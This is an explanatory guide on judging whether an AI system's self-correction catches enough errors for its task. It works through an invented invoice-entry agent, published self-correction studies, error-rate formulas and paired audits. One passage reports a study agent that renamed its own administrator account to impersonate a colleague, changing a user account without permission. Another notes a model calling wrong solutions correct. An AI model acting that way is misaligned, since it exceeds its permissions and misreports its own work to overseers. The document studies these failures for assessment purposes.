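# How to assess whether an AI system's self-correction is adequate for its task

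## What self-correction mechanisms do and what adequate means

A self-correction mechanism is any part of an AI system that looks for errors in the system's own work and repairs, withholds or escalates the affected output. Escalating an output means passing it to a person or a safer procedure instead of releasing it. For example, a chatbot may reread an answer before showing it, a coding agent may run tests and rewrite a function that fails, and a drone may break off a landing when its camera software gives a doubtful reading of the ground. The component that accepts or rejects an output is called the checker. It can be the model that produced the output, another model, or an ordinary program.

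Much of the research concerns large language models (LLMs), which generate text, code or actions. Anyone about to rely on a self-correction mechanism needs to know whether it catches and repairs enough errors for their task, which is a narrower question than most of that research addresses. The running example is an invented agent, a language model that acts through software, which enters 10,000 supplier invoices a month into a company's accounts. Without checking, it gets 400 of them (4%) wrong. The company can tolerate 50 (0.5%).

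### Four parts, each of which can fail alone

A self-correction mechanism has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error, repair it, and decide whether to stop, retry or escalate. In another invented example, a supplier's invoice lists 12 cartons at €85 each, which comes to €1,020 plus €204 in tax at 20%, for a total of €1,224. The agent misreads the quantity and enters 21 cartons, so the accounting software computes a total of €2,142.

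If the system only rereads the figures to check that they agree with one another, it misses the error and the entry goes through, because the figures do agree.

Suppose instead that the check compares the total with the printed €1,224 and rejects the entry. The mechanism must then find the field that is wrong. If it changes the unit price to €48.57 instead of correcting the quantity, the total becomes €1,223.96, which passes a check with a five-cent tolerance. The supplier receives nearly the right payment, but the stock records show nine cartons that do not exist. Repair can fail even when the mechanism picks the right field. For example, if a stamp covers part of the digit on the scan, the second reading might give 13. The mechanism can also fail when deciding whether to post the entry. If three readings give 13, 21 and 13, none matches the printed total, but a loop with a limit of three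 attempts and no route to a clerk posts the last one.

Experiments also show that finding mistakes and fixing them are separate abilities. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) took 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for tasks such as sorting words, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best language model, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none 53% of the time. The team then told PaLM 2 where each mistake was and let it continue from there. Depending on the task, it corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers and made between 0% and 11% of the right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the bottleneck, which seems correct for those models. Still, their deliberately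 simple repair method left more than half of the wrong answers wrong even when PaLM 2 was told exactly where the mistakes were.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports an even wider spread for detection alone, with a Claude model detecting 10% of errors and GPT-3.5 detecting 82%. These models are old, and the figures don't indicate how current ones perform, but a gap that large is a good reason to measure detection separately. Repair also has limits. In *Journey Before Destination* (2025), a model that reasons about images retried the steps where it had misdescribed the picture, and three attempts fixed over 90% of them. In the remaining cases the model probably lacked the visual knowledge to describe the image correctly, so more retries would help little.

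### The main kinds

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some of these steps, called reflections, re-examine an answer the model has already reached. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what reflections achieve. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, used another model to mark every point where a candidate answer appeared, and graded each candidate. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

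A reflection on an answer that was already right has nothing to correct. The share of wrong first answers that ended up right is therefore more useful to an assessor than a count of reflections, which does not show that share.

A prompted second pass revises the answer in separate steps rather than within the chain of thought. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model writes a draft, criticises it in specific terms, and rewrites it to address the criticism, for up to four rounds or until the criticism contains a stop signal. This is intrinsic self-correction, meaning revision by the same model without outside information. Revision inside a chain of thought is also intrinsic, unless the model can call tools along the way.

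A separate checker model judges another model's output. Tyen and colleagues trained a small checker on four of their five tasks at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It beat a much larger prompted model on four of the five tasks, but correctly located only 6% to 38% of mistakes. Their simulations suggested that on most tasks a checker needs about 60 to 70% accuracy before the share of wrong answers repaired exceeds the share of right answers spoiled.

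An external check uses evidence from something other than a model's judgment, such as a test run, a proof checker, a database or a measurement. The invoice agent would have one if it looked up each quantity in the company's purchase orders. In the programming version of *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a function and up to six unit tests (short programs that each check one behaviour), runs the tests, and after a failure writes itself a note about what went wrong before trying again. These tests are only partly external, because the computer determines whether a test passes but the model chooses what to test.

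Robots and vehicles use run-time monitors, which watch a system while it operates and trigger a corrective action when it seems about to break a safety rule. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) explains that monitors are needed because nobody knows in advance every environment a robot will meet, so design-time checks do not carry over reliably to operation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose vision network was trained on a fixed list of categories that does not include dogs. Rerunning the network cannot produce the right label. At best, a monitor can detect that the output is unreliable and have the car do something safe.

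The harm from false alarms is also clearest in monitors. An emergency brake that stopped the car for every object a laser sensed would be safe but almost useless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore treats unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability, to be weighed against the gain in safety.

### Adequacy as a relation

A self-correction mechanism is adequate for a task if, on the inputs the system will actually receive, the residual error rate stays at or below the tolerated rate. The residual error rate is the share of all items for which the system's output is wrong after the mechanism has acted.

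Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices in a month and gets 400 wrong. The checker rejects 370 of the wrong entries. Revision fixes 300 of these, 60 go to a clerk, and 10 go out still wrong after revision. The checker accepts the other 30 wrong entries. It also rejects 96 correct entries, and revision introduces errors into 24 of them.

| Quantity | Definition | Invented month |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate (c) | Share of initially wrong outputs that are right after the mechanism has acted | 300 of 400, or 75% |
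| Handled rate (h) | Share of initially wrong outputs that the mechanism corrects or escalates before they do harm | 360 of 400, or 90% |
| Corruption rate (γ) | Share of initially right outputs that are wrong after the mechanism has acted | 24 of 9,600, or 0.25% |
| False acceptance rate | Share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts | 30 of 400, or 7.5% |
| False rejection rate | Share of right outputs that the checker rejects | 96 of 9,600, or 1% |
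| Residual error rate (u) | Share of all items that leave the system wrong | 64 of 10,000, or 0.64% |

This mechanism corrects nine in ten errors and cuts the number of wrong invoices from 400 to 64, but it is still inadequate because the company's limit is 50. It would have met the limit, with 40 wrong invoices left, if it had not also introduced errors into 24 correct ones.

A claim that self-correction improves accuracy compares a system with its accuracy before correction, whereas a claim of adequacy compares it with a requirement. A method that improves accuracy on one population can also reduce it on another. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects, their repair method would raise a system's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower that of a system starting at 99% to 92.8%. The method fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates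 in both cases, but the stronger system has far more right answers to spoil.

General capability is no substitute either. A more capable model usually leaves fewer errors for the mechanism to find, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) cites evidence that models that solve mathematics problems well still struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* also hypothesizes that the errors strong models do make are deeper and harder to correct.

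A developer may want careful checking and ask for it in the prompt, but that doesn't ensure the model checks carefully. In Self-Refine's mathematics runs, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances, although it had solved only 74.8% of the problems. If both figures cover the same problems, at least 19 in every 100 solutions were wrong but accepted, so the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong solutions accepted) was at least 76%.

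### History: the gains of 2023 and the survey of 2024

The models in this part are long out of date, but the mistakes in experimental design still appear in both papers and vendors' claims.

Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine improved results by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but the gains varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while the mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Across all three models, the gain in mathematics was between zero and 0.2 points, but it exceeded 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

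Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 80.1% to 91.0% in Python. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests that the model wrote for itself. Of the programs that passed those tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. (This differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the checker accepts.) They also tried reflection without tests on 50 hard problems in Rust. It scored 52%, compared with 60% for the plain model and 68% for reflection with tests.

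Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey that first appeared in June 2024, asked which of the reported gains survive fair conditions. They sort methods by the source of feedback. It may be intrinsic, from the same model under a prompt. It may be external information: tools such as code interpreters, knowledge from a search engine, human feedback or a stronger model. Or it may come from fine-tuning, which is further training, here on examples of criticism and revision. They then looked at what each experiment had compared with what, and found several faults:

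- Some experiments used the true answers. Reflexion's question-answering runs told the model after each attempt whether it had matched the reference answer. A method for computer tasks, RCI, left right answers untouched, so it could never spoil one.
- Some started from a handicapped draft. For certain tasks Self-Refine's prompt for the first attempt contained wrong examples or instructions, and the prompt for revision contained proper ones. Studies on removing harmful content often never asked for harmless text in the first place.
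- Some gave the reviser resources that the drafter could equally have used. RARR, a fact-checking method, searched the web to correct answers but not to write them. Other studies gave the reviser stronger fine-tuning than the drafter.
- Many had no strong rival at similar cost, such as sampling several answers and taking the majority.

After setting these cases aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a prompted model corrected itself using its own feedback on general tasks, which matches an earlier negative result from Huang and colleagues. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can verify each name separately. Correction did work with reliable external feedback, and with fine-tuning on large data sets, often of more than 100,000 examples. The analysis covers work up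 to May 2024. A later addition notes that OpenAI had since used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to recognise its own mistakes, so the negative finding applies to prompting and should not be extended to models with that kind of training.

Some of these faults matter more than others when assessing a deployed system. Using the true answers as feedback invalidates the result, because the system will not have those answers in use. A weak first draft or search on only one side of the comparison is less serious, because the error rate measured for the finished system still holds. However, the comparison may credit self-correction with gains that a better first prompt might have achieved for less money.

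### Three difficulties that recur

The right answer is often unknown when the system runs. If the company had a reliable record of what each invoice should say, it would hardly need the agent. It usually has only partial information, such as a purchase order for some invoices and a printed total for most, and the mechanism can check the agent's work only against that information.

The checker and producer may also share errors. A model that reads a smudged 12 as 21 may well do so again when it rereads. A blind spot is a class of errors that a checker accepts no matter how often it is asked to check. The mechanism should therefore be tested on errors the system made in its own work. Planted errors, which a tester inserts to see whether the mechanism catches them, are easier to obtain, but they may fall outside the blind spot and make the checker look better than it is.

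The failures that matter most may also be rare. Ferreira and colleagues note that rare conditions are under-represented in the training data of perception systems, and that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so a monitor cannot rely on low confidence alone to detect errors. For the invoice agent, the equivalent might be a forged change of bank details that occurs once in 10,000 invoices and sends a large payment to a thief. It would add 0.01 percentage points to the residual error rate, and a clerk who audits 200 randomly chosen invoices that month would have a 2% chance of seeing it.

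## Working out how much error the task can tolerate

Under a limit of 50 wrong invoices a month, a payment to a thief counts the same as a mistyped cost centre. The company therefore needs to set a separate limit for each type of harm before any testing. If it tests first, it will be tempted to adopt whatever limits the system meets.

### Listing the harms

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on safety systems in industrial plants, describes workshops that process engineers use to find out what can go wrong. Specialists go through a plant section by section and combine each property, such as flow or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more", "as well as" and "other than" to identify possible deviations. For each deviation, they record the causes, consequences, existing protections, frequency and severity.

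The same routine works for invoices. "More" applied to the amount gives an overpayment, "as well as" applied to the invoice gives a duplicate, and "other than" applied to the payee gives a payment to the wrong account. The company in the invented example might end up with this list:

| Error | Can the company undo it? | Must be caught before | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cost centre | Yes, by rebooking it | The monthly closing | Only the overall 50 a month |
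| Wrong quantity in the stock records | Yes, after a stock count | The next reorder | Only the overall 50 a month |
| Invoice paid twice | Usually, if the supplier cooperates | The payment run | 5 a month |
| Payment to a thief's account | Rarely | The payment run | One in ten years |

Lundteigen defines a risk acceptance criterion as the threshold above which a risk must always be reduced. Offshore oil companies often set theirs at losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, once in 10,000 years. Such thresholds are hard to set because they imply that some harm is acceptable. The risk reduction factor is the initial risk divided by the tolerable risk. If a tank would exceed its design pressure once in five years and the owner tolerates this once in 10,000 years, the factor is 2,000.

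For invoices as a whole, the factor is 400 divided by 50, or 8. If a forged change of bank details arrives once a month and the company tolerates one getting through every ten years, the factor is 120, so the mechanism has to stop 99.2% of these forgeries.

The deadlines matter because an error found after the payment run has already done its harm, and so does not count towards the handled rate. Retrying also cannot fix an error that nobody can undo. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks in simulated web services. Depending on the model, at least one attempt succeeded on 85% to 92% of the tasks, but all five succeeded on only 42% to 86%. An agent that sends payments therefore needs a limit on failures per attempt.

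A list of wrong results can leave out harm done along the way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) specifies a task by its intended outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and its budget. In one of its examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Even if the answer had come, the agent would have changed a user account without permission. The invoice agent needs a similar rule, such as never editing a supplier's bank details.

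### The handled rate that the limit requires

The wrong outputs that leave the system come from two places. Some were wrong at first and the mechanism failed to handle them. If e is the unaided error rate and h the handled rate, they make up e(1 − h) of all items. The others were right until the mechanism spoiled them. If γ is the corruption rate, they make up (1 − e)γ. The residual error rate is the sum:

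u = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)γ

If u* is the tolerated rate, the lowest handled rate that meets it is

h = 1 − (u* − (1 − e)γ) / e

For the invoice agent, e is 4% and u* is 0.5%:

| Corruption rate (γ) | Right invoices spoiled per month | Original errors that may remain | Handled rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 87.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.6 | 40.4 | 89.9% |
| 0.2% | 19.2 | 30.8 | 92.3% |
| 0.4% | 38.4 | 11.6 | 97.1% |
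| 0.5% | 48 | 2 | 99.5% |

If the corruption rate is above about 0.52%, the mechanism itself makes more than 50 right invoices wrong, so no handled rate is high enough. There are 24 right invoices for every wrong one, so each extra 0.1 percentage points of corruption raises the handled rate the company needs by 2.4 points.

The unaided error rate is also unlikely to stay at 4%. If a batch of unfamiliar invoice layouts raised it to 6%, a mechanism with a handled rate of 92.3% and a corruption rate of 0.2% would leave 65 wrong invoices instead of 50. To stay within the limit at 6%, it would need to handle 94.8%. It makes sense to base the requirement on the highest error rate the company expects, and to test the mechanism against that requirement.

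### How many escalations people can absorb

A system that sent every invoice to a clerk would have a handled rate of 100% and save no work. The requirement therefore needs a second limit, on the share of invoices sent to a clerk. In the example, this limit is 5%, or 500 invoices a month, which would take a clerk 50 hours at six minutes each.

This limit constrains false alarms as well as missed errors. If the agent only escalated invoices and never repaired them, it would have to send the clerk at least 350 of the 400 wrong ones. That leaves room for at most 150 right ones, so the checker could reject at most 1.6% of the right invoices. A checker that rejected 3% of them would send the clerk 638 invoices in total. The company would then have to either pay for more hours or let the agent repair some entries itself, which brings back the risk of corruption.

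The formula also treats every escalated invoice as correctly handled, which is true only if the clerk makes no mistakes. With 500 escalations and a 2% error rate, the clerk would add ten wrong invoices, a fifth of the monthly allowance. Wang and colleagues point out that the capacity of human oversight depends on reviewers' workload and the evidence they have. A clerk who receives the scan, the purchase order and the reason for the rejection will probably do better than one who receives only a warning.

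### Long tasks

The invoices are separate items, so a wrong entry in one need not affect the next. In other tasks, the steps build on one another, and a single uncorrected error can ruin the result. If an agent carries out 1,000 steps with a residual error rate of 0.1% per step, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a faultless run is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a rate of about 0.001% per step, a hundred times lower.

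Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps an agent can complete with an overall chance of success s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a system has an even chance of completing a 693-step task, but for a 99% chance the task can be only 10 steps long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the system can complete with the same chance of success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task without errors by having models vote on each small step.

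Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never corrects an error. Experiments contradict both assumptions.

Errors can make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong sums. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. For susceptible models, a per-step error rate measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones.

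Errors can also cluster in a few runs, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. If half of an agent's 20-step tasks carry a 1% risk of error per step and the other half 9%, the average is 5%. Independent errors at 5% would give 36% faultless runs, but the mixture gives 48%. In APIFlow-Bench, models completed 74% of chains of 20 subtasks, compared with the 41% expected from their success rates on single subtasks. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to this kind of correlation and partly to their grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step. Because of the grading, the gap overstates how far real errors depart from independence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

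Published time horizons are not enough to show whether an agent is reliable enough for a task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, which would make the horizon for 80% success about a third as long. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of under nine minutes. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

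However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, and the pooled curve flattens as if the rate were falling. Repeated runs of the same tasks can, under further assumptions, distinguish a falling rate from a mix of easier and harder tasks, and in Zhao's reanalysis they gave no evidence of a falling rate for any model. Running the actual task at its full length is safer than extrapolating from a published horizon.

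The requirement changes if later steps can repair errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These parameters are illustrative, but they show how to adapt the formula. A contaminated run recovers before it fails in 25 of 30 cases, or 83%, and this share replaces the handled rate. The effective failure rate is then 17% of 3%, or 0.5% per step, and 0.995 to the power of 100 is about 60%, which matches the model. A long task with good recovery can therefore tolerate frequent errors if the agent finds them before taking an action it cannot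 undo.

### Diagnostic coverage and what carries over from hardware

Engineers have long set numerical requirements for machines that check themselves. IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, covers electrical and programmable systems that act in dangerous situations, for example by closing a valve when the pressure rises. One of its measures is diagnostic coverage, the rate of dangerous failures detected by automatic self-tests divided by the rate of all dangerous failures (Schneider Electric glossary, *DC*).

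A hypothetical pressure sensor can fail dangerously in three ways. Its reading freezes 50 times per billion hours, drifts 30 times and drops out because of a broken wire 20 times. A self-test that detects frozen readings and broken wires but not drift catches 70 of these 100 failures, so its coverage is 70%. Engineers grade coverage as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts undetected failures to a tenth.

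In the invented month, the invoice checker rejected 370 of 400 wrong entries, so its coverage was 92.5%, which is in the medium band. This comparison is incomplete because coverage measures only detection, not failed repairs or spoiled entries.

Much of the method still applies to AI systems. A company can base the requirement on the harm that failures could cause, count undetected failures separately from detected ones, and divide the necessary risk reduction among protections. Lundteigen splits the pressure tank's 2,000-fold reduction between a safety function that fails at most once in 100 demands and another system that fails at most once in 20. Multiplying the two reductions is valid only if a fault in one system does not affect the other.

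The sensor's 70% coverage is calculated from a list of failure modes and their rates, and nobody has such a list for a language model. An assessor can only sample the system's errors and measure the share that the checker catches. The result applies only to that mix of inputs and that version of the model. For example, a new supplier with an odd invoice layout can introduce a kind of error that wasn't in the sample.

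Lundteigen reads the current 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions, partly because training data specify an AI system only implicitly and engineers cannot review it as they would conventional code. Newer documents are less restrictive. The technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, a successor series, TS 22440, has much the same scope and gives specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's project record shows that voting on the committee draft of the series' third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

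The second use in TR 5469 is the most practical for the invoice agent. If a supplier's bank account has changed in the past month, an ordinary program could hold every payment to that account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. The company can specify and test that rule without knowing how the language model fails.

### Tasks without a clear right answer

An invoice has a correct quantity, so any other quantity is an error. If the agent also answered suppliers' questions about late payments, the company would have to decide what makes a reply wrong before it could work out how much error to tolerate.

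Fixed constraints are the easiest to check. The invoice number and amount in the reply must match the accounts, and the reply must not promise an unapproved payment date. A program can check every reply against these rules, but a reply that passes can still be rude or fail to answer the question.

The rules also need testing. Wan and colleagues required each of their automatic graders to fail an agent that did nothing, pass a reference solution, and fail the same solution with its evidence corrupted. A reviewer who then attacked the finished grader still found six faults. In 18 of the 226 chained tasks, the grader also checked intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention, and no model passed any of these 18. Wan and colleagues leave open whether this caused the failures, but an agent should be told every rule it has to meet.

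A rubric, meaning a written list of criteria with a scale for each, can cover tone and completeness. It leaves out whatever the people who wrote it did not foresee, so they should try it on real cases before setting the limit. When Wang and colleagues tried their scheme for classifying agents' errors on 20 failed runs, they found 14 points where its categories did not fit, including runs that reached the right answer by a faulty process. A total score can also hide a serious fault behind good marks elsewhere, so a reply that promises money the company does not owe should fail whatever its tone.

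For the remaining cases, the company needs two clerks to judge each reply separately and a third to decide where they differ. This is too slow to run on every reply, so the company can use it to set the standard for a test but not to check replies in daily use. It also misses any error that all the clerks would make, such as a shared misunderstanding of the payment terms.

The clerks' disagreement also limits how strict the requirement can be. If they disagree on 3% of replies, the error rates they report could differ by up to three percentage points, so the company can't reliably tell whether the system meets a 0.5% limit until it decides whose judgment to use. It can narrow the definition of a wrong reply until the clerks agree more often, or keep the strict limit for the fixed constraints and set a looser one for the rest.

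## Measuring what revision corrects and what it spoils

Once a company knows what handled rate it needs, it has to measure the rate its mechanism achieves. Comparing accuracy before and after revision shows only the net change. Suppose the invoice agent gets 80 of 2,000 invoices wrong, and revision raises its accuracy by three percentage points. The mechanism may have corrected 60 errors and spoiled nothing, or corrected all 80 and spoiled 20 correct entries. In the first case it needs to catch more errors, and in the second it needs to change fewer correct entries.

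### The paired audit

To separate these cases, the company has to follow each item through the revision. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls this a paired audit. It works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of the items the system will actually receive, and establish the right result for each one without using the system.
2. Run the system and save each output just before the mechanism acts on it.
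3. Let the mechanism act, and save the output again.
4. Score both versions by the same rule, fixed in advance.
5. Count how many items fall into each of the four combinations of right and wrong.

In the invented example, the company audits 2,000 invoices, and the agent escalates none of them:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Right before | 1,914 | 6 | 1,920 |
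| Total | 1,980 | 20 | 2,000 |

Revision corrects 66 of the 80 invoices that were initially wrong, a correction rate of 82.5%, and spoils 6 of the 1,920 that were initially right, a corruption rate of 0.31%. Accuracy rises from 96% to 99%, and a vendor could truthfully say that the mechanism reduces errors by three quarters, but 20 of the 2,000 invoices are wrong after revision. This residual error rate of 1.0% is twice the company's limit.

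The limit allows ten wrong invoices in this sample. Even if the mechanism spoiled no right entries, 14 would still be wrong. If it still spoiled six, it could leave only four of the 80 original errors, so it would have to correct or escalate the other 76. If a mechanism escalates items, the table needs a third column for them.

Both scores must measure the same thing. Reitich gives the example of a checker that only issues verdicts. If the first score records whether an answer is right and the second records whether the checker calls it right, the table gives false acceptance and false rejection rates but doesn't measure correction. The score must also come from outside the mechanism. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) reports an "overshoot rate" of 8.2%, which is the share of tasks on which the system's own error score rose noticeably after a revision. This differs from a corruption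 rate because it would miss cases where the system replaced a right answer with a wrong one and was confident in it.

### When revision breaks even

Let p0 be the share of items that are right before revision and p1 the share that are right afterwards. The items that are right at the end either started right and stayed right, which is p0(1 − γ) of the total, or started wrong and became right, which is (1 − p0)c. Adding these and subtracting p0 gives the change in accuracy:

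p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

For the 2,000 invoices, the first term is 4% of 82.5%, or 3.3 percentage points gained. The second is 96% of 0.31%, or 0.3 points lost. The equation only adds up gains and losses, so it holds exactly for any sample with both sets of scores, but the rates may differ for next month's invoices.

Revision improves accuracy when the first term is larger than the second:

c > γp0 / (1 − p0)

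The multiplier p0 / (1 − p0) is the number of right items for each wrong one. It is 3 when 75% of the outputs start right and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a mechanism that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every error. The table shows what happens to an invented mechanism with a correction rate of 30% and a corruption rate of 3%:

| Accuracy before revision | Gained | Lost | Change in percentage points |
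|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 1.5 | +13.5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.25 | +5.25 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.3 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 2.85 | −1.35 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 2.97 | −2.67 |

Breaking even is a much weaker standard than adequacy. With a corruption rate of 0.31%, the invoice agent's mechanism breaks even if it corrects 7.5% of the errors. It has to correct 95% of them to meet the company's limit without escalation.

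### What published totals leave open

Most papers report only accuracy before and after revision. The best-known negative result is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), in which Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. After one round of intrinsic self-correction, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183.

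Reitich worked out what these totals imply. The model must have spoiled eight more answers than it corrected. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so it corrected zero to nine answers and spoiled eight to 17. The correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The corruption rate lies between 4.2% and 8.9%, which is high for a system that starts with 21 right answers for each wrong one. The experiment is good evidence that this prompt made GPT-4 spoil right answers, but it does not show whether GPT-4 could correct wrong ones.

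More favourable results have the same gap. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares self-correction methods on about 100 items from each of seven question sets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 22.1 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but by only 1.1 points on a set of commonsense questions. Reflexion raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points with external tools and lowered it by 18.8 points without them.

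Models initially scored 18.6% on GPQA and 80.0% on the commonsense questions, so GPQA had far more wrong answers to correct and far fewer right ones to spoil. The GPQA score is suspiciously low, because random guessing would score 25% if the benchmark kept GPQA's usual four options. Part of the gain on GPQA may come from a first prompt that failed to get usable answers. We can't tell from CorrectBench's averages whether this happened, because they don't show which answers changed.

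### The rates belong to a procedure

It is tempting to treat the correction rate as a property of the model, so that a company could look it up once. Reitich's experiments show why this fails. In one of them, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then solved them again with another model's worked solution in front of it. The two models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, swapped roles:

| | Llama, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama's solutions |
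|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (40%) | 263 of 327 (80%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 (27%) | 10 of 173 (6%) |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Llama lost 16 percentage points and Mistral gained 51. The swap changed the correction and corruption rates as well as the starting accuracy. Mistral's gain looks less impressive when compared with using Llama alone, which scored 83.8% on the same problems, only 1.4 points below Mistral with Llama's help.

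Adding material to the prompt can change how often revision spoils correct work. Reitich took 357 Python programs that Llama had written and that passed their tests, and asked Llama to revise them. Llama broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the same task, Llama broke 100. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because 83 programs broke only with Mistral's material and 11 broke only without it. Reitich left out the 603 programs that had failed their tests. To make up for the extra damage, revision with Mistral's material would need to fix at least 72 more of those (12%) than plain revision does, and nobody measured whether it did.

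The order of the options can also change the correction and corruption rates. In another of Reitich's tests, a third model, Qwen 2.5, chose among four answers that Llama had given to each of 200 GSM8K problems. Qwen chose Llama's original answer 79% of the time when it was listed first, but only 28% of the time when Reitich shuffled the list. With shuffling, the estimated correction rate rose from 26% to 35%, and the corruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. Overall accuracy changed by only five problems, which could be chance, so a company tracking only accuracy would hardly have noticed the fivefold rise in corruption.

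A company should therefore repeat the audit whenever it changes the revision prompt, the material the reviser receives or the model. Reitich's experiments all use small open-weight models, and the effects may be larger or smaller in stronger ones.

### Why some studies find gains and others losses

How much revision helps depends heavily on how easily the model can check an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested several models on satisfiability problems. Such a problem lists conditions, for example "A is true or B is false", and asks for values of the variables that meet all of them. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. A second look raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across all the models, it removed about two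 thirds of the errors on average.

Stav and colleagues report that revision spoiled at most 2.1% of answers on these problems and up to 13.25% on two sets of harder questions. These are shares of all answers, so they understate the corruption rate, which is the share of initially right answers that revision spoils. The 13.25% comes from Claude Haiku on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Haiku got only 35% of the questions right at first, so the 13.25% amounts to 38% of its right answers. It corrected 20% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

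On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku started at 11%. Revision spoiled 77% of its right answers and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones, but accuracy still rose to 13.5% because there were about eight wrong answers for every right one. The increase was not statistically significant, and the pattern looks more like swapping one guess for another than finding mistakes. At the same rates, revision would reduce accuracy from 96% to about 23% on a task where the model started at 96%.

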